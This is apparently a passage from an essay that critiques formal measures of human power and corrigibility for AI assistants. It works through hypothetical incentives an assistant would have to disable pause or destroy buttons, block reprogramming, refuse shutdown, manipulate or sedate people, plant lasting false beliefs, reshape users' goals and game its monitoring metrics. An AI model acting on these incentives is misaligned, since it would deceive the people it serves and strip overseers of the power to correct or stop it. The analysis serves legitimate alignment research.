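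The setting is a game in which actions can change the players' policies as well as the state. For example, typing a new program into a terminal replaces the AI's policy. The rules for such changes belong to the environment, and neither player controls them. The score at time t, for a later time n, is

$$\max_{p(\pi^H)} I\big(\pi^H_t\,;\;\pi^{AI}_n \;\big|\; s_t, \pi^{AI}_t\big),$$

where $\pi^H$ is the person's policy and $\pi^{AI}$ the AI's. It is a channel capacity, but the input is the person's whole way of acting and the output is the AI's later way of acting. The maximum covers only policies that are "cognitively accessible" to the person, meaning ones they could think of and carry out.

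An assistant that carries out every order gives the person a great deal of empowerment, but it scores zero on this measure if nobody can reprogram it, because its policy never changes. Turner makes the same point about an AI that copies a person's movements.

Interference by the AI lowers the score. Suppose a person can install any of 16 new policies, for a score of 4 bits. If the AI blocks the change a quarter of the time and keeps its old policy, the score falls to 3 bits. If it disables the terminal before the person reaches it, the score is zero. Turner illustrates this with a room whose walls a person and an AI can paint red or blue. The person can use a terminal to reprogram the AI, and the AI can switch the terminal off, persuade or manipulate the person, or force a colour. For almost every reward that depends only on the state of the room, the AI's best policy is to force one of the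 colours, which gives the lowest possible score.

Turner offered the score as a measurement, and added a note saying so after commenters took it as a proposal. In the essay, Turner calls the measure unsafe for a smart AI to optimize against and gives several reasons. The AI could raise its score by letting people modify it in trivial ways, and it could score highly while doing the opposite of whatever they ask. The formula also doesn't count harm to the person making the correction, so an AI that killed someone just before making the change they had requested could still score highly.

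In the comments, one reader points out that the room example defines manipulation in the rules of the game. In a real application, an AI could freely use any form of manipulation the designer forgot to define. Another commenter notes that there may be far more bad policies than good ones. If there are 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones, an AI that lets people choose any of the bad ones but none of the good ones scores 166 bits, while one that offers all the good ones and no bad ones scores 100. This commenter suggests weighting policies by how much people might want them, and measuring how hard each one is to find instead of counting it as either accessible or not.

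In *tailcalled comments on Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, the longest criticism, tailcalled imagines a person locked in a box with a computer that gives full control over the AI but needs a password. Some sequence of keystrokes would give the person enormous influence, and it is hard to define "cognitively accessible" in a way that excludes that sequence. According to tailcalled, an AI trying to maximize the score would first offer harmless changes to its policy, such as how it would react in situations that never occur, because a major change could stop it from earning more of the score later. It might also offer real control only to people who behave in ways that nobody would choose.

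Turner fairly replies that these points concern a use the essay didn't propose. They are convincing objections to using the score as an objective, and most of them are familiar. The harmless changes resemble the switches in the hall, the password resembles Cannell's string of keystrokes that transfers a fortune, and doing the opposite of every request resembles the swapped wires. Measuring influence over the AI's policy instead of the state of the world doesn't remove the problems that come from counting options.

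### When an assistant lets people switch it off

Heitzig and Potham treat correcting a robot as one of the goals a person might have. In their example, a robot has a pause button and a destroy button, and it decides whether each one works. The person's possible goals include having the robot paused or running, and destroyed or intact, so each working button adds one bit to the person's power. The person's baseline power in the rest of their life is y bits while the robot is running, but only x bits while it is paused or destroyed. The robot's objective therefore increases when it makes the buttons work and decreases when the person uses them.

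Let p be the share of steps on which the robot expects the person to want it paused. When x and y are both large, the robot makes the pause button work if

$$p\,\gamma_r\,(y - x) < 1.$$

With γ_r close to 1, p must therefore be below roughly one over the number of bits the person loses by pausing. In Heitzig and Potham's numerical example, y = 100, x = 90 and γ_r = 0.99. The robot allows pausing if p is below about 1/11. Because destruction is permanent, it disables the destroy button unless it expects the person almost never to press it. By their approximation, the chance of a press would have to be below about 1 in 1,100 per step.

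These thresholds look too generous. The main text of the paper penalizes low power with $2^{-\xi\eta y}$, but the appendix that derives the thresholds uses $y^{-\xi\eta}$. With ξη = 1, the appendix's penalty is 1/100 while the robot is running and 1/90 while it is paused, which is a small difference. The penalty in the main text is 1,024 times as large when the robot is paused. With that penalty, the condition for a working pause button becomes

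$$p\,\gamma_r < \frac{2^{\xi\eta}-1}{2^{\xi\eta(y-x)}-1}.$$

In the same example, p must now be below about 1 in 1,000. The appendix's figure would make sense if 100 and 90 were numbers of attainable goals, but then the person would lose only 0.15 bits by pausing.

The table applies both conditions, with γ_r close to 1 and ξη = 1, to this example and to arrangements A and B. The simpler rule is only a rough guide for A and B, where the numbers of bits are small.

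| Case | Bits lost by pausing | Highest p allowed, as one over the bits lost | Highest p allowed with the main text's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement B | 1.58 | 63% | 50% |
| Arrangement A | 4 | 25% | 6.7% |
| Heitzig and Potham's example | 10 | 10% | 0.1% |

By either rule, the more a person relies on the assistant, the weaker its incentive to let them pause it. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this, writing that the robot will likely allow pausing unless people rely on it too much. The loss y − x grows when the assistant becomes more helpful, which people want, and when they become less able to manage alone. The threshold depends only on the difference, so both changes weaken that incentive.

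The assistant's estimate of p raises another problem. People have the most reason to pause an assistant when it is behaving badly, so an assistant that often behaves badly should expect to be paused often. By this calculation, that assistant has the most reason to disable the button. The example leaves out the possibility that the assistant is wrong about what is good for people, so the pause button's only value in it is the extra bit of choice.

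The corruption flag could supply the missing reason, because an assistant that expects to become hostile with some probability should want people to be able to stop it. Heitzig and Potham don't combine the flag with the buttons, but the combination would protect the person only if they can manage without the assistant. Suppose the worst a corrupted assistant can do is leave the person with one possible outcome. Under A, pausing it also leaves them with one, so the button doesn't protect them, whereas under B pausing it leaves them with four. A designer who wants a working pause button therefore also has to limit the person's dependence on the assistant.

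### Reliance on real chatbots

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about how much people already rely on AI assistants. In *Who's in Charge?*, they used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations held between 12 and 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They mainly looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning signs that a conversation could give someone false beliefs, replace their judgments about values with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. They also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, including reliance.

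The scale for reliance has four levels. At the lowest, the AI is one resource among many. Mild reliance includes checking with the AI often or feeling uncomfortable without it. People with moderate reliance have difficulty functioning without the AI and feel distress when it is unavailable. People with severe reliance can't function without it, and might write that they can't get through the day.

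Severe reliance appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. At 100 million chatbot conversations a day, the figure Sharma and colleagues use to show scale, that would be at least 10,000 daily. The rate of moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose steadily with the level of reliance, as did the share of those conversations with signs of actual harm, such as regret over a message the AI had written. In one group of conversations, people spent 50 to 100 or more exchanges asking the AI what to say to romantic partners and seemed to send its messages nearly word for word.

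People also seem to like such conversations. Among chats that users rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Training an assistant on users' approval may therefore do little to discourage such conversations.

The study can't show that the chatbot caused the reliance. People in crisis may both lean on a chatbot more and be easier to mislead. The ratings cover single conversations, so they don't show whether anyone's reliance grew over time. Claude models did the rating. More than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Among conversations that users had rated, the share of moderate and severe cases rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues caution that this could reflect a change in which users submit ratings.

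The larger gap here is that the study didn't try to measure what people could still do alone. Its definition of disempowerment concerns what happens to someone in a given situation, not their abilities. For example, Sharma and colleagues don't count it as a loss of empowerment when people can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. That may well be a good exchange, but it reduces what people can do when the satellites fail, which is the quantity that distinguishes arrangement B from arrangement A.

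Ordinary usage records have the same gap. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest that the lower bound on goal revelation they compute from interaction logs could help track a gradual loss of human control. In those logs, people under A would reach all 16 outcomes and people under B only 12, so A would look better. Seeing the difference would require recording what people manage to do while the assistant is unavailable, such as during a service outage.

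## What an assistant can still exploit in goal-based measures

To compute individual power, an assistant needs a list of goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one. Designers specify these or the assistant learns them, and a mistake in the goals or the model can make a harmful action look helpful. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break their approach, and they name the choice of goals and the model of the person as places where "wishful thinking" could creep in.

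### Which goals are on the list

The seven switches in the hall added nothing to individual power because no listed goal involved them. Suppose the designer avoids listing goals by making every state of the hall a goal. Neither of the papers behind the measure works out this case, but individual power over three steps then equals empowerment counted by final states. It is 6 bits with the doors blocked, for the 64 switch settings, and 2.32 bits with the doors open, for the five places, so an assistant that maximizes individual power blocks the doors again.

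A hand-written list of goals avoids this, but Heitzig and Potham warn that misspecification and manipulation can distort it. One reason is that some goals come in many more variations than others. Suppose someone has a music service with 1,000 songs and a car that can take them to their doctor or their sister. If each song is a goal, the measure falls by 0.003 bits when they lose the car and by 8.97 bits when they lose the music. One of the axioms requires the measure to treat all goals alike, so the designer can't give seeing the doctor extra weight, even though listing a goal in a thousand variations has the same effect as giving it a thousand times the weight.

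The other reason is that some goals are much broader than others. "Be somewhere on Earth" holds whatever the assistant does. If a person's list has four rooms and 1,000 goals like this, blocking all four rooms lowers their individual power by only 0.006 bits. The extra goals don't affect which of two situations ranks higher for that person alone, but they matter when the assistant weighs that person against somebody else. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the assistant would block all four rooms to give another person, who can already attain 100 goals, a 20% chance of attaining one more. Anyone who can add such goals to a person's list can therefore make that person look powerful and leave their real options with little protection.

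The alternative in Heitzig and Potham's appendix, which treats every possible continuation as a goal, does away with the separate list. Individual power then follows a recursion:

$$2^{I(s)} = 1 + \gamma_h^{\zeta}\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s)^{\zeta}\; 2^{I(s')},$$

where p(s′ | s) is the chance that the person gets to s′ next if that is where they are trying to go. The computer no longer has to sum over goals, which saves a lot of work. For the working switches, without a discount, the right-hand side grows from 1 to 9, 73 and 585 over three steps. For the open doors it reaches only 28. The designer no longer chooses a list, but still chooses what counts as a state, and that choice decides whether the switches count.

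Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report that a robot maximizing attainment capability can game the choice of its own goal family. They leave the analysis and a proposed fix to the system's architecture to a companion manuscript. An assistant could do this only if its actions affect the list of goals, for example if it updates the list as it learns. Heitzig and Potham expect designers to take the list from language models, which have learned what people in general want, so that the assistant needs no data about one person's possible goals. It would then be hard for an assistant to change the list by influencing the person it is helping. But such a list will tend to miss goals that few people share.

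### Errors in the model of the person

The assistant's model predicts how the person would act under each goal, including how often they would make mistakes or come to harm. Suppose someone can attain eight goals, or 16 with a motorbike, but each day with the motorbike carries a risk of an accident that permanently leaves them with one goal. With γ_r = 0.99 and ξ = η = 1, the assistant provides the motorbike if it believes the daily risk is below about 1 in 1,400. Suppose its model predicts a risk of 1 in 5,000 when the true risk is 1 in 500. The assistant then expects the motorbike to reduce the sum it tries to minimize from 12.5 to 8.1, but the sum actually rises to 21.7.

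Errors like this don't average out, because the assistant looks for the action with the highest estimate. If 100 actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of half a bit, the best-looking action will seem about 1.25 bits better than it is. This gap grows as the assistant compares more actions.

Records of what people do can't correct all of these errors either. Individual power includes goals the person has never pursued, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that interaction logs can't be used to estimate a person's ability to reach them. Someone who has never tried to change jobs leaves no evidence of how the attempt would go, so the records may never contradict a model that gives them a 90% chance of success. The paper's guarantees hold for the modeled person, and apply to the real one only as far as the model is accurate. The researchers suggest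 refining the model through interaction and bounding its error, but haven't done this yet.

The assistant may also be able to manipulate its estimate of how reliably a person chooses. Heitzig and Potham suggest letting this reliability, β, vary with circumstances and estimating it from observations, possibly including brain recordings that indicate mental workload. This gives the assistant a good reason to let people sleep and not to interrupt them. But it gains just as much if the estimate rises while the person chooses no better than before. On a ten-item menu, raising the estimated β from 3 to 5 raises individual power from 2.25 to 3.15 bits. If the estimate depends on signs of calm, a sedative might raise it.

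Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. An assistant that predicts someone won't cook may stop buying ingredients, so the person doesn't cook. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this and suggest that the assistant could use its model to answer counterfactual questions, such as what the person would do if nobody acted on the prediction.

### Useful falsehoods

Heitzig and Potham admit that their objective might lead an assistant to plant false beliefs about other people, as in the invented case of the two neighbours and their shared path. They expect this to happen when accurate expectations lead everyone to a bad result. In the neighbours' case, the claim is false only briefly, because each neighbour clears the path once they trust the other.

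Other cases require lasting deception. Suppose every fisher in a village does better by overfishing, whatever the others do, and the stock is collapsing. An assistant could preserve everyone's future options by falsely convincing each fisher that the others are watching and will report overfishing. It would have to maintain the deception for as long as there are fish to protect.

Heitzig and Potham write that such effects occur only when they increase measured human power, so it isn't clear whether they are undesirable. This defence assumes that the measure includes everything that matters about the fishers' situation, but the measure doesn't account for whether their beliefs are true unless a false belief stops them from attaining a goal.

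The proposed penalty compares people's beliefs about each other with the assistant's model of how people behave, and is meant to encourage the assistant to share that model. If the model is wrong, the assistant can reduce the penalty by persuading people of its mistake. The penalty also covers only beliefs about other people's behaviour, so it does not apply to a false claim about a medicine or about the assistant itself.

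### Changing what the person wants

So far the assistant has had no reason to change anyone's goals, since individual power is summed over the same list of goals whatever the person wants. Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle ground between this and goal inference, in which the assistant starts out not knowing what the person wants and gradually learns it. The sum over goals becomes an average, weighted by how likely the assistant thinks each goal is. This would make the assistant more useful, because it could concentrate on the options the person cares about.

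But it also lets the assistant raise the score by changing the person's mind. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that someone wants to be a violinist, which they have a 20% chance of achieving, and 10% sure that they want an office job, which they have a 90% chance of getting. With ζ = 2, the score is log₂(0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.9²), or about −3.10 bits.

| What the assistant does | Score (bits) | Gain (bits) |
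|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3.10 | |
| Raises the chance of a music career to 50% | −1.71 | 1.39 |
| Raises the chance of a music career to 80% | −0.61 | 2.49 |
| Talks the person into wanting the office job (now 90% likely) | −0.45 | 2.65 |

Talking the person out of music scores higher than even the most successful help with it, and is probably much easier. With the unweighted sum, the persuasion would leave the score unchanged, so an assistant whose other work happened to change people's ambitions would have no reason to avoid that effect.

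### Harms's measure of power

In 2024, AI alignment researcher Max Harms proposed a measure that tries to separate what people get from what they bring about. Harms wanted a formal account of an AI that keeps people in control of it, and started from the idea that people have power when their values affect the world through their actions. The measure represents a set of values as a function v that gives every outcome a number between −100 and 100.

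1. Draw two sets of values, v and v′, independently from a fixed distribution Q.
2. Let the person act on v, while everything else in the world responds as if they held v′. Rate the outcome d by v.
3. Let the person act on v′, with the world again responding as if they held v′. Rate this outcome, d′, by v as well.
4. Subtract the second rating from the first, and average over many draws:

$$\text{power} = \mathbb{E}\,[v(d)] - \mathbb{E}\,[v(d')].$$

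The world responds to v′ in both cases, so only the action can make a difference. In Harms's example, Queen Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. If her orders came from random values, each food would be equally likely and she would get an average of 13.3.

| Alice's servants | Acting on her values | Acting on random values | Power |
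|---|---|---|---|
| Bring what she orders 70% of the time | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
| Always bring what she orders | 70 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Ignore her orders and read her preferences from her body language | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Force her to order pizza, then bring it | 80 | 80 | 0 |

With the servants who read her body language, Alice eats pizza every day, but she has no power because her orders make no difference. The last row addresses a commenter's question about why the AI wouldn't steer people into asking for pizza if that is easiest to provide. Here the servants make Alice order pizza whatever her values are, so her own values and random ones lead to the same meal, and the two ratings cancel. If the servants force her order only half the time and otherwise obey her, her power is half of 56.7. Harms suspects that any pressure on a person's action that comes from the AI rather than the person's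 values reduces power, but hasn't proved it.

The distribution Q has to stay fixed, because otherwise the AI could raise the score by making people's values more random. Suppose the measure drew values from what the homeowner probably wants, and rated the outcome 100 if she got her way about the house and 0 if not. If she is 99% likely to want to keep it, her power is about 2. If the AI unsettled her until she was equally likely to want to keep it or not, her power would be 50. Realized influence has the same fault. With Q fixed at equal odds, the score is 50 in both cases, so the AI gains nothing by unsettling her.

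However, Q is a weighted list of goals, so choosing it raises the same difficulties as choosing a goal family. Harms gives simpler values more weight and calls this choice somewhat arbitrary.

### What went wrong with it

A fixed Q removes the AI's reason to change people's values, but Harms points out that it doesn't make the AI averse to changing them. An AI that could increase someone's power by completely reshaping their values would still do it. Harms therefore multiplies the increase in power by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how similar the person's likely values are to what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. One candidate is e^(−D), where D is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For example, if the AI's influence raises the chance that the homeowner wants to sell from 1% to 10%, the factor is about 0.87. An AI that could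 increase her power by 20% this way would still gain.

Harms and several commenters found more serious problems. The factor discourages the AI from discussing the history of philosophy with someone, because the conversation might change their mind in ways they would welcome. It also discourages the AI from protecting people against manipulation by others, because their values would then differ from what they would have been without the AI. Harms agreed with the commenter who raised this and added that the AI might manipulate people on outsiders' behalf, to reproduce the influence those outsiders would have had.

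Similar problems arise over long periods. If the AI did nothing, people would presumably replace it with another AI, which might change their values, and the original would then have a reason to change their values in the same way. When Harms averaged the score over time, an early order kept its weight after the person had changed their mind, and the AI had a reason to refuse to shut down, since people might want its help later. Harms suggests giving most of the weight to the present.

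The worst problem comes from subtracting the average score under random values. Suppose everyone values getting their favourite drink at 100 and getting the other one at 0, and half of the possible values favour tea and half coffee. If the AI brings what people order, power is 100 − 50 = 50. Now suppose that whenever someone orders tea, the AI also destroys the world's coffee, an outcome that coffee lovers rate at −100 and tea lovers still rate at 100. When someone orders coffee, it destroys the world's tea. People who act on their own values still get 100, but the average for random values falls to 0, so power doubles to 100. Harms called the subtracted term somewhat worrying in 2024 and later added a warning that the formula is critically flawed, conceding that it gives an AI an incentive to ruin the universe.

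Even before that, Harms advised against basing training mainly on any such formula, and preferred training on carefully chosen examples of good behaviour. A commenter replied that the examples could reflect a jumble of different ideas about manipulation, so it would be a matter of luck whether the AI generalized correctly. Harms accepted that the examples have to start as a jumble, chosen to be conservative and uncontroversial, and would train the AI to stay passive in situations they don't cover.

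### Maximizing less strictly

Heitzig and Potham allow for the possibility that their measure is wrong. Their assistant chooses each action with a probability proportional to $2^{\beta_r Q}$, where Q is now the action's score in bits and β_r sets how strictly the assistant maximizes. They see β_r as a compromise between two risks. A low value leads to more actions that are harmful by the measure's own standard, while a high value leads to more actions that only seem helpful because the model is wrong or the measure leaves something out.

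Suppose that, because of a modelling error, one harmful action looks three bits better than each of 20 others.

| β_r | Chance of choosing the overrated action |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 3 | 96% |

These chances would be the same if the action really were three bits better, so lowering β_r reduces help as much as it reduces harm. A lower β_r also gives little protection when the choice recurs and the harm is permanent. With β_r = 1, an assistant that faces this choice ten times has a 97% chance of picking the harmful action at least once.

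The right β_r also depends on how many actions the assistant has. If one action is good and 1,000 others are each five bits worse, an assistant with β_r = 1 picks one of the bad ones 97% of the time. Describing the assistant's actions in finer detail therefore changes its behaviour, just as describing the switches in finer detail changes the person's score.

### Using power as a limit

Another option is to give the assistant an ordinary task and use human power only to rule out some ways of doing it. In one version that Heitzig and Potham describe, the assistant works out what its user wants and helps with it, but may take an action only if people can then expect at least as much power as if it stayed at its present level:

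$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[2^{-L(s')}\big] \le \frac{2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma_r},$$

where P(s) is everyone's aggregate power now and L(s′) is the long-term aggregate from the next state on. The assistant gains nothing by raising power above the limit, so it has much less reason to fill someone's house with switches. It could still use them to compensate for something else it takes away, if the goal list includes them.

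Heitzig and Potham note that a rule against any decrease in power might be impossible to satisfy. A flood, for example, reduces people's power whatever the assistant does. The rule can also block ordinary choices. For the traveller with a ticket to one of eight towns and γ_r = 0.9, the right-hand side of the condition is about 1.1 before they leave, and the left-hand side is 10 once they have left, so the assistant is not allowed to let them go.

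However, an assistant that cancels every departure satisfies the condition. The traveller's present power depends on how the assistant behaves, and a traveller who can never leave has zero bits of power both today and tomorrow, so it doesn't decline. The designer could instead compare the traveller's future power with the power they would have without interference, but then no rate of cancellation satisfies the condition. Someone still has to decide which losses of power the person should be free to choose.

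### Measuring without rewarding

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using the floor they compute from interaction logs to monitor assistants. They advise against training on it, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. An assistant that gains nothing from a high reading has no reason to produce one dishonestly. With 10,000 interactions, a company could estimate how often people attain their goals to within about one percentage point. But somebody has to label which goal each person was pursuing and whether they attained it, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues caution that the estimate is only as good as those labels. If the assistant supplies the labels, its mistakes will affect the estimate.

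Keeping the reading out of training may not be enough. A company that builds 20 versions of an assistant and releases the one with the best reading is still selecting for high readings, though much less strongly than training would.

The score can also rise because people give up on hard goals. Suppose that out of 100 requests, 60 concern easy goals that people attain 95% of the time, and 40 concern hard ones that they attain 10% of the time. The overall success rate is 61%. If people stop pursuing the hard goals, it rises to 95%, although nobody has become more capable. To notice this, the company would also have to record which goals people have stopped pursuing.
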